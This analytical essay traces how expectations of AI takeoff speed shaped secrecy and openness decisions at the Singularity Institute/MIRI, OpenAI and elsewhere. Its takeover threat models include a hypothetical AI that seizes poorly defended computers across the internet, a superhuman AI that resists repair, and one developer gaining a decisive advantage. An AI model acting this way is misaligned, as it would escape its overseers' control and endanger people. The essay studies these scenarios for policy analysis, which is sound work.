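# How Beliefs About Takeoff Speed Shaped Secrecy and Openness at AI Organizations

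## How can expected takeoff speed be a reason for secrecy or openness?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers' estimates of how long it would last range from hours to decades. Since the 2000s, several organizations that develop AI have given the expected speed of takeoff as a reason for publishing their work or keeping it secret. They include the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that wrote about dangerous AI long before the industry was large, and OpenAI, whose founders promised in 2015 to share their work with everyone.

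If takeoff lasts weeks, the first group to start may finish before anyone else can respond. Publishing a method could put a careless group in that position, which is a reason for secrecy. If takeoff lasts years, many groups will go through it at the same time and will probably discover what any one of them withholds, which weakens the case for secrecy. Both arguments need more premises than they seem to.

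### Fast and gradual takeoff

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, measured takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. On their scale, a fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one takes years or decades. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used different ranges in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom, so people who use the same word may expect different speeds.

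Takeoff speed matters for decisions about publishing because it determines whether outsiders have time to react. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts hours to months and leaves them almost no time. A gradual (or slow, or soft) takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist.

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed an economic definition of slow takeoff in 2018 that avoids the phrase "human-level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while output that grows by 3 percent a year takes around 23 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be an unprecedented economic upheaval. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*,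 recalled hearing him compare it to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for fast takeoffs by Christiano's definition, which are periods when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a span four times as long. It found two, both before 3,000 BC. One of them, around the beginning of agriculture, rests on sparse records. Fast takeoff in this sense therefore has little precedent. But Christiano's definition is based on the whole world's economy, and a laboratory could see its own systems improve rapidly well before world economic growth sped up.

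Speed is also distinct from discontinuity, a jump in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. This forecast doesn't require a break in the trend, but most of the change would be over before a legislature that takes three years to pass a bill could respond.

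Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, points out that the gradual view also includes this loop. The two views disagree about what the loop must include. On the fast view, software research is enough, and vastly superhuman AI arrives within months of its full automation. On the gradual view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, which takes years and visibly affects the economy along the way.

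Cotra mainly discusses a confusion between takeoff speed and timelines, meaning how long it will be until human-level AI arrives. She suspects that many people who do not fear a catastrophe have come to expect something they call general AI very soon, followed by a long wait before it transforms the physical world. A short timeline makes a decision about publishing urgent, but the value of a head start depends on takeoff speed. People who expect slower progress after human-level AI usually expect slower progress towards it too, which makes it harder to tell afterwards whether a decision was based on beliefs about timelines or about takeoff speed.

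### What a developer can open or close

A developer can publish papers that describe its methods and results. It can release code, so others don't have to rebuild a method from its description. It can release weights, the trained parameters of a model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. It can keep the weights and sell or give others access to the system, which lets it monitor their use and cut off access. It can also disclose which unreleased models it runs internally, what they can do, and how much of its own research they perform.

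In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (circulated as an Oxford technical report in 2016 and published in *Global Policy* in 2017), Bostrom used a somewhat different list: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He treated openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Viktoriya Krakovna likewise asked in *Clopen AI* (2016) which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

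The distinctions matter because each form of openness affects rivals differently. Papers, code and weights help a competitor catch up, while access to a finished system helps much less. Disclosure about internal systems reveals how far ahead a developer is but not how to catch up, though even this may do harm. Bostrom cites a simple model in which more transparency about capabilities makes competitors race harder and lowers the chance of a safe outcome.

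### Alexander's argument against open AI

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman presented OpenAI in December 2015, they told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs were probably better than a few and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. They argued that if a villain got hold of it, the AIs of the well-meaning majority would contain him. Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He set the villain aside and described a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. His argument has six premises.

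1. Building an AI without safety testing is quicker than building one with it, so Dr. Amoral wins any race that starts level.
2. Dr. Good can win only with an advantage, for instance because the ablest researchers understand the danger and join him.
3. Publication removes the advantage. Somebody will always be willing to run the newest design at once, so the most careless developer sets the pace.
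4. Control is difficult. An AI that behaves well with the intelligence of a cow may not behave well when it is superhuman, and by then it may resist repair. The testing must come early, and it takes time.
5. Takeoff may be fast, in which case little time separates the first useful AI from one that nobody controls, and no balanced population of AIs has time to form.
6. Openness protects against a lesser evil. An owner of AI with too much power is bad, and human extinction is far worse.

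Alexander concluded that developers should keep the design of such an AI secret, as they would the design of a nuclear weapon. He used an analogy to evolution to argue that a fast takeoff is possible. Going from cows to hominids with spears took twenty million years, but going from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He suggested that once researchers have the basic principles, further progress may only require more computing power. The analogy is weaker than it looks because natural selection never favored scientific ability as such, whereas developers try to make every intermediate system useful, which is a reason to expect smoother progress.

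He said explicitly that the conclusion depends on takeoff speed. If AI moves slowly through the human range and people can adjust it along the way, he wrote, the remaining worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense in that case. He also considered a fast takeoff with obedient AI, in which a system could overpower the US military before the government noticed and so should be kept from villains. In his account, then, a fast takeoff favors secrecy whether control is hard or easy. He hardly discussed a gradual takeoff in which control is hard. Publication would then help outsiders find flaws but also help careless developers keep up, and his premises don't determine which effect is larger.

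The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that Dr. Amoral already has a supercomputer that can run the plans he downloads. Bill Hibbard's direct reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), begins its discussion of takeoff with the computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. The second assumption is that Dr. Good is ahead. If Dr. Amoral is ahead, secrecy across the field protects his lead, and the essay does not show how an outsider could tell which doctor runs a given laboratory. Alexander ended in doubt. He guessed that OpenAI was an act of desperation in a race that was already heating up, and he hoped its leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. One of those leaders, Ilya Sutskever, discussed the essay in a private email.

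### Bostrom on the closeness of the race

Bostrom reached a conclusion similar to Alexander's, but his argument depends less on takeoff speed. He saw few objections to openness in the short term. Free code and published algorithms spread existing techniques at almost no cost, and he expected the gains from faster progress to exceed harms such as military use. He was less sure about the medium term, because firms that cannot profit from their ideas may spend less on finding them.

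He judged the long-term effects of openness by two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions such AI empowers use it for the common good. Openness affects both mainly by making the race between AI developers closer. Developers who all have the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so more of them reach the front at about the same time.

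Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a large lead can pause to do this. In a tight race, a developer who pauses loses the lead to someone less careful, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them will go ahead without safeguards. Safety measures that slow a system down create the same problem. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

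Openness has conflicting effects on the political problem. It makes a small group less likely to capture the benefits of AI, which was Musk's argument for it. But it also reduces the chance of what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one coordinated decision-making authority at the top. He thought the lack of a singleton might be catastrophic, because an uncoordinated world may be unable to contain some cheap and destructive technology.

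Openness can even help a small group to win. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which building the AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given one at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers has each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

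If *ry* = 0.1 and the group has ten members, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the loner to find all five ideas unaided. If four of the five are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to find the remaining one. Publication therefore greatly improves the loner's chances relative to the group's. If there is also a hardware overhang, meaning idle computing power that one last idea could put to use, the loner's discovery might set off a fast takeoff.

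Bostrom counted the help of outsiders as a reason for openness. Developers deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its power, because power gives quicker feedback, so outside critics may do more for safety than for capability. He therefore wanted developers to share safety techniques and to be open about their goals. He leaned against openness about science and source code in the final stages of development, at least from the standpoint of someone whose first concern is the survival of future generations. Someone who puts people now alive first has more reason to want AI developed quickly, because nearly 1 percent of those people die each year.

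He called all this tentative, and he added a point about timing that Alexander had missed. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so the laboratory could start open, collect the near-term benefits and close later. But because the laboratory can reverse its policy, being open now doesn't assure anyone that it will share its later results, especially if it already plans to close.

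### A six-month lead

A small calculation shows what takeoff speed adds to Bostrom's race. Let one developer be six months ahead of the next, and let both need the same time to complete takeoff once they reach human level. (Six months is a round number for the example, not a measured gap between real companies.)

If takeoff lasts three months, the leader starts in month 0 and finishes in month 3, before the rival starts in month 6. If the leader publishes its method at the outset and the rival can use it at once, both start in month 0 and finish together. If takeoff lasts 36 months and the leader keeps its method secret, the rival still starts in month 6, so the leader works alone for six months and alongside a rival for the remaining 30.

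| Takeoff length | Leader's policy | Months the leader is alone in takeoff | Share of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Secrecy | 3 | 100% |
| 3 months | Publication | 0 | 0% |
| 36 months | Secrecy | 6 | 17% |
| 36 months | Publication | 0 | 0% |

In general, the leader is alone for a share of takeoff equal to its lead divided by the length of takeoff, or for all of it if the lead is longer. Christiano said much the same in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014). He thought very fast changes in capability could give one developer a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a superiority great enough for complete world domination, especially if the changes took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Cotra says a country six months ahead in AI can probably impose its will on the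 others if those months amount to centuries of progress in military technology.

The example is simplified. Publication rarely lets a rival catch up completely, since the rival may lack the computing power. If publication cuts the lead from six months to two and takeoff lasts three months, the rival starts its takeoff one month before the leader finishes, which may be too late to matter.

Bostrom's pause is also possible in either a fast or a slow takeoff. A leader with a six-month lead can spend all six months on safety before takeoff and still start level with its rival, whether takeoff then lasts three months or thirty-six. Takeoff length matters if the leader pauses for longer than its lead. If it starts three months after its rival, the rival will already have finished a three-month takeoff, but will be only a twelfth of the way through a thirty-six-month one.

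Leads also change in length, and Kokotajlo has argued on both sides of this issue. In 2019 he argued that secrecy could be decisive even in a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that a power thirty years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered them, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when technology moves ten to a hundred times faster. He predicted that the leading AI companies would "go quiet", using public research while they kept their own secret.

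The 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a central step of the original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Fifty unshared ideas are a six-month lead over a rival who finds 100 a year, but an 18-day lead once that rival finds 1,000 a year. If every developer keeps all its ideas secret, the lead in time holds steady, like the gap in seconds between two identical cars accelerating up a ramp. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up too, and the lead in time shrinks sharply.

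Secrecy can still be useful in a gradual takeoff even after this correction, but its value depends on how much of all discovery happens inside one organization. Recursive self-improvement within a single company would raise that share, and Kokotajlo still thought that 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

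### Why the forecast does not settle the policy

A takeoff forecast implies a policy only when combined with a view about which danger is worst. Alexander worried most about an AI that escapes control. If the worst danger is misuse instead, secrecy can make sense at any takeoff speed. Bostrom imagines a stage of biotechnology at which engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. The more independent actors can make such a microorganism, the more likely it is that one of them will release it, by accident or on purpose. A developer who expects takeoff to last twenty years could keep a model's weights closed for this reason alone.

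Fear of concentrated power, by contrast, is a reason for openness, because outsiders see the secretive leader who finishes in month 3 as the problem. Krakovna thought many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the creation of general AI, and the choice of its values, to a few. Hibbard wanted public opinion to be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. Some people who forecast a fast takeoff continue to call for openness. Larsen, who argues for a slowdown by agreement between the United States and China, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo and his co-authors, in a plan he discussed with Lawfare the same year, propose that both countries be very transparent about AI research to prevent a race.

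This position is coherent as long as it specifies the form of openness. If a laboratory discloses what it runs internally, others can object in time. Open weights may not help at all. In *My takeaways from AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) expected open models to fall too far behind in a fast takeoff to act as a check on the leaders. This is a milder criticism of openness than his in 2015, when he thought it would put careless people in a winning position.

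Beliefs about takeoff speed are also a matter of degree. Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose publication does good worth *B* if takeoff is gradual and harm worth *H* if it is fast. With a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, publishing is worthwhile only if *B* is more than half of *H*. Anyone who counts extinction as part of *H* will keep quiet even if they think a gradual takeoff is twice as likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against choosing a strategy on the assumption of a fast takeoff, since the strategy itself may make one more or less likely.

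### Testing a stated reason

Developers with the same forecast can adopt opposite policies, and they always have commercial motives too. A developer's claim that it closed or opened something because of expected takeoff speed is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of its actual reasons. Four consistency tests help in assessing such a claim.

A belief about takeoff speed can be a reason for a decision only if the people who made the decision already held it. Emails, charters and dated essays can show that they did, but a rationale that first appears after the product launch is not evidence of this.

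A belief about takeoff speed supports an organization's choice only if it favors that choice over the real alternatives. Expecting a fast takeoff is a reason to withhold code and weights, but a poor reason to withhold safety techniques. Bostrom thought sharing those techniques was plainly good as long as doing so revealed little else. If a developer cites takeoff speed without naming the danger it has in mind, no one can test its reasoning.

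The test of covariation is whether a developer's policy on openness changes when its belief about takeoff speed does, as it should if the belief drives the policy. Bostrom's scheme of starting open and closing later complicates this test, because a developer following it would change its policy as human-level AI got closer, even if its expected takeoff speed stayed the same. To credit a developer with such a scheme, one would want evidence that it had planned this from the start.

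A laboratory's policy is better evidence that it acted on a belief about takeoff speed if the policy required giving something up. Openness attracts recruits who want to publish, gives a laboratory outside standards to measure its work against, and brings prestige. Secrecy brings monopoly profits. A young laboratory that publishes in order to hire, or an established one that keeps its weights private and sells access, might therefore do the same with no opinion about takeoff. Forgone revenue or a delayed product is stronger evidence, though even a developer that makes such sacrifices may have had other motives for them. Bostrom remarked in a note that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are, and such groups can easily conclude that the work is safest in their own hands.

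## Why did early believers in a sudden takeoff disagree about publishing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 and became the best-known defender of the view that takeoff will be sudden. Before that, he had wanted to build AI in the open. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts below human intelligence and rises above it through recursive self-improvement. He wanted its core architecture to be open source, so that anyone could read the code, use it and submit changes.

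His reasons were mostly practical. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. In a closed project every new idea uses up staff time, whereas in an open one a good enough idea attracts more programmers. He expected businesses to adopt the architecture because it made software cheaper to write, and their improvements to flow back to the project. He also considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably 2005, before nanotechnology arrived. He saw AI as the way to prevent that disaster, so he thought anything that sped it up was good.

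Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source part. In a note added after the institute was founded, he wrote that it did not currently plan to develop AI that way and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. If the problem turned out to be harder than expected, he wrote, the open-source strategy would still be a valid fallback. His stated reasons for this first step away from openness were about staffing, and he did not mention careless rivals or the speed of takeoff.

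A year later, a programmer asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source software, and whether it thought sharing its early work would be bad. Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in July 2001 that the institute might open-source the development of tools.

In the thread *Is this safe/prudent?* on Extropians, a futurist mailing list, one writer linked disclosure to how hard it would be to start a seed AI. If a program must pass some threshold of complexity before it can improve itself, the writer argued, only something like the Manhattan Project will succeed. The writer considered both the Singularity Institute and a popular open-source effort candidates for such a project. If the threshold is low, enough brains or luck will do. The writer thought that persuading the public would then make sense only for someone who would welcome antiterror raids on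 AI developers.

The resources needed to start a sudden takeoff are a separate question from its speed. Someone who thinks only a huge project could start one can recruit help in public, while someone who thinks a lone programmer could do it has reason to fear that any published hint may be the last one needed. Yudkowsky began keeping his work private when he lowered his estimate of the resources required, which fits this reasoning, though his own explanation was simpler.

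The institute went on publishing about safe design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI would need. Later in the decade, the institute's staff limited what they would discuss, and they evidently thought some aspects of the foundations of AI were dangerous. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, they invited people to work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and on "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

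Attitudes to Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, changed in the same period. In 1999 Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and said a thousand programmers would be playing with its source code if they could get it. About ten years later, *Let's reimplement Eurisko* proposed rebuilding the program. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. One commenter was glad that Lenat's code was still unpublished, because this approach led "only to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and not to Friendly AI, the institute's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit.

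### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on leaks

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared recursive self-improvement to compound interest. A fixed investment that pays a constant return grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the returns are reinvested, growth depends on what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and becomes exponential. He argued that human researchers, with roughly constant brains, already produce something like exponential progress, and that if the research also improves the researcher, the process should either peter out or explode. A smooth takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns that happened to be exactly right.

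He added that an AI might suddenly acquire resources. He imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then took over poorly defended computers across the internet. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster. The fifty years would then shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. He didn't think anyone could calculate the whole trajectory, so he made only qualitative predictions.

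Hanson summarized this as a guess that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky did not correct the figure, and replied that a two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week. Hanson also took rapid change seriously. He thought history gave reason to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. They disagreed mainly about locality, meaning whether one project could take off while the others stood still.

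Hanson thought that no single AI project could get far ahead of the others, largely because information leaks. New technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard, after which groups that share improvements rarely lose to loners who start from scratch. He divided an AI system into its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning the many small modular features that developers can add one at a time. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and most developers use similar architectures, the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Leaks and shared standards would limit inequality between projects even if nobody intended to cooperate. Developers who still feared losing could agree to share information or buy shares in one another.

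Yudkowsky replied that AI programs of the time hardly traded knowledge at all. Two programs that see the same apple form separate concepts of it, so neither can directly use what the other learns about apples. This happens even with two copies of the same source code, and the problem is much larger when the architectures differ. A program can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to a program built differently. Major algorithms might be worth selling, but only a few had ever spread widely. A system that could understand and install such algorithms could already do AI theory, and he expected takeoff to have begun by then. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them.

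Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how many powerful architectural insights there were to find. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective (2^20), which he considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over. By the same arithmetic, if rivals learned ten of the twenty insights, the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of about a million to about a thousand. Hanson had seen little sign of such a series of insights in AI research, where he found many variations on a few recycled architectures.

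If Hanson was right, secrecy would do a project little good. Its rivals would learn most of what it knew anyway, and it might lose access to the standards and content that the others shared. Yudkowsky's position also weakens the case for secrecy, because publishing improvements does little harm if other designs cannot use them. But his argument was only about trade between AI systems. A rival could still copy a complete program without translating anything, and human researchers could read about an abstract idea and apply it to their own designs. So on his view, a project has most reason to withhold finished code and its deepest theoretical ideas.

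Yudkowsky didn't think sharing would save humanity, because even if every AI traded insights freely, biological people could not install the improvements and the economy of AIs would leave them behind. When Hanson asked whether he worried more about how the winners of the race would treat the losers or about the AI turning on its creators, he chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". He thought an AI would have to modify itself a billion times without changing its values, and that a single missing value could turn a utopia into a dystopia. In 1999, by contrast, he had been content for a seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

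That change of mind probably mattered more for secrecy than his beliefs about speed, since both the open plan and the later caution assumed recursive self-improvement. Once he thought almost any hastily built AI would be fatal, helping others build one seemed dangerous. He also expected an AI with verified goals to improve more slowly in some respects, because it would sometimes have to wait for verification. Anna Salamon, a colleague, once described the institute's task as discovering differential equations before anyone unconcerned with friendliness discovered algebra. A group with that task cannot publish the basic results it finds along the way.

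Hanson saw a drawback to this position. If Yudkowsky had revolutionary clues about AI that the rest of the world lacked, Hanson asked, "why can't he tell us?" Outsiders cannot distinguish a secretive group with important knowledge from one that is mistaken. Hanson also pointed out that a person who engages with critics may learn that the critics are right. Some of the institute's supporters came to understand that it would not release any advances it made toward AGI, and at least one worried that a secret AI project would scare off donors. Yudkowsky returned to the question of whether a takeoff would occur within one project or across the whole economy in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

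### Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development

According to *SIAI critique*, Bill Hibbard's account of his dispute with the institute, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was for a time its director of research, had earlier seen takeoff speed as a key point of disagreement between the institute's supporters and critics. In 2008, Hibbard made an early case for openness in *Open Source AI*. He argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. He drew on his experience developing open-source software and described this evidence as anecdotal.

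In the same year, Goertzel and the Singularity Institute co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, was then predicting that takeoff would take only weeks, so the institute's support for public AGI code might seem odd. In his debate with Hanson, he listed OpenCog among the things the institute had done to become more credible. He said that critics had told the institute they would not support an organization that did not develop code, but that after it joined OpenCog, "nothing changes". He did not try there to reconcile the project with his view of takeoff.

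Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave the fullest argument for openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They reported that the institute by then preferred closed approaches. Both were working on OpenCog, and they described their own preference for openness as an intuition with qualitative reasons behind it. They doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds.

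Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also argued that a secret project is less secure than it looks, because outsiders may seize it by force, its leadership may be subverted, or a member may defect with what he knows. Public code gets more criticism than private code, and outside theorists can find specific flaws in a published design. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists could copy an open AGI project and turn it into something terrible. But terrorist groups had made little use of the plentiful public knowledge about dangerous technologies, apparently because the people who join such groups can seldom turn published research into working systems. They conceded that no one could estimate how far this protection extends.

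Their argument is weaker when applied to the kind of developer who worried Alexander, a competent researcher in a hurry. Such a researcher has the engineering skill a terrorist lacks and could use an open codebase immediately.

Goertzel and Pitt did not rule out a sudden takeoff. They thought it was easy to imagine an AGI going from human level to far beyond it in days or even minutes, but hard to judge how realistic this was. They called comparisons with nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific". No one had taken an AGI through this process, and it might hit unforeseen bottlenecks or accelerate in unforeseen ways.

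They treated takeoff speed as partly the developers' choice. They argued that a system that has to consult people and other AGIs whenever it modifies itself will improve more slowly than one working in isolation, and is less likely to drift in an unwanted direction. Their case for starting early was in effect an argument about hardware overhang. The same design ideas would produce slower progress on 2012 computers than on those of ten years later, so serious work in 2012 would leave more time for ethical theory to keep up.

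Goertzel and Pitt argued that openness could help by producing many AGIs with similar ethics, which could restrain one that went wrong. But they acknowledged that a community of AGIs gives no protection if one member has a hard takeoff and its values change in the process. They hoped the others would hold enough of the available computing power to respond in time. Their case therefore depends on takeoff being slow enough for a response, or on developers keeping it slow.

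That second condition is difficult to meet with open code. Anyone who copies the program can delete the requirement to consult others, and the copy without it will improve faster. In their paper, Goertzel and Pitt considered an "AGI Nanny", a system with about human-level intelligence that would police the world and stop anyone from building more advanced AI prematurely. They imagined one team building the Nanny while a rival team rushed to build a self-improving AGI, each with its own version of the same codebase. In such a race, open code helps the hasty team at least as much as the careful one.

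### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default

The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in a November 2018 strategy document that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018). Most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed the document, though several colleagues had helped write it. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

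MIRI described its work as "deconfusion", or finding concepts clear enough to think about AI safety without talking nonsense. Its recent projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI hoped to find a method that people could understand and direct from the start. It gave five reasons for keeping such work private.

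1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders.
3. Researchers would make progress faster if they spent less time on exposition and felt no pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
4. Insights from deconfusion might help people build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
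5. Even when such fears proved silly, it was better to examine them before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

Most of these reasons concern the pace of research. Soares illustrated the second reason with Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Soares thought other researchers could wait for MIRI's ideas to mature, just as scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations. For the third, he cited startup founders who found it easier to concentrate while their companies worked in secret, though he did not consider better focus a major reason on its own.

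The fourth reason is also partly psychological. Researchers had told MIRI that they avoided whole areas of thought because they could not tell where an idea might lead. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. But these researchers already believed their ideas might be dangerous, and a retreat also removes ordinary distractions. Their reports are reasonable evidence that privacy relieved their anxiety, but weak evidence that it improved their research.

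Only the worry that safety research could also advance capabilities is directly connected to takeoff. Soares explained it with two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes computation safer but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread any discovery of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If a theory of safe AI resembled probability theory, publishing it might open new routes to powerful AI.

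MIRI thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight it had, because an idea's consequences may take five or ten years to appear. It concluded that delays in publication might have to be very long. Its doubt that it could identify safety techniques that reveal little else helps explain why it did not follow Bostrom's advice to share them.

Soares did not mention takeoff speed when he argued for the policy, but he did discuss timelines. He reasoned that if existing deep learning methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's theories would have no time to influence how people built it, so a leak would matter less. A leak was more worrying if AGI was far off and others had years to develop the concepts. People at MIRI disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if they were short. By this reasoning, MIRI should have become more willing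 to publish if it came to expect AGI soon.

Takeoff speed can still affect the argument indirectly. A leaked insight could set off a sudden takeoff, whereas in a gradual takeoff it would bring dangerous systems somewhat closer. Soares's concern makes sense in both cases, and he didn't base it on either.

In 2018, AI researchers routinely posted their papers free online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's break with this custom the most extreme reaction its reporters had yet seen to questions about openness in potentially dangerous research. The London company Conjecture later adopted its own policy on hazardous information. Others in the debate thought that people who worried about AI risk romanticized what secrecy could do for them.

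MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find recruits harder to attract and evaluate, receive less feedback from outside scientists, and have more trouble persuading donors to support its work. It would also lose the benefits of helping other researchers make progress, and keeping secrets would create social and logistical difficulties. Soares said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less scarce, and public outreach no longer seemed to be what MIRI did best, so the drawbacks had become acceptable. He did not say that anyone's estimate of takeoff speed had changed.

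### From private research to public advocacy

In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the largely private research it had begun in 2017, and its research leaders started to look for more promising directions. In 2018 they had predicted that nondisclosure would significantly speed up the work on net. The disappointing result doesn't refute this, because the problem may have been too hard for any group under any policy. But outsiders could not examine most of the work, so they had little chance to find mistakes or suggest fixes.

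In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI now thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to reach an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

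MIRI could warn the public about AI and still withhold any technical idea that might help someone build it. But it did reverse its view of outreach. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI's aim was simply to make research progress, and that too much of the effort inspired by concern about AGI was already going into persuasion.

Judged by the consistency tests, takeoff beliefs played a limited role in this history. They certainly came before the institute's policies, since Yudkowsky wrote about self-improving AI before the institute existed and defended a takeoff lasting weeks ten years before the nondisclosure policy. They were also a reason for some of what the institute did, such as its reluctance to share advances toward AGI.

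Yudkowsky's expectation of rapid self-improvement does little to explain why he and the institute changed their approach to openness, because he held it throughout. He planned an open-source AI in 1999 and a private one soon afterwards. The institute helped to found OpenCog in 2008, made most of its research private in 2018 and had turned to public advocacy by 2024. Yudkowsky was still defending a sudden takeoff against Christiano in 2021. The institute's own people attributed the changes to the resources required to build a seed AI, the demands of potential donors, the drawbacks of secrecy and the failure of a research program. The growing conviction that an AI with slightly wrong values would be fatal probably mattered too, though it concerns how hard AI is to control, not how fast it improves.

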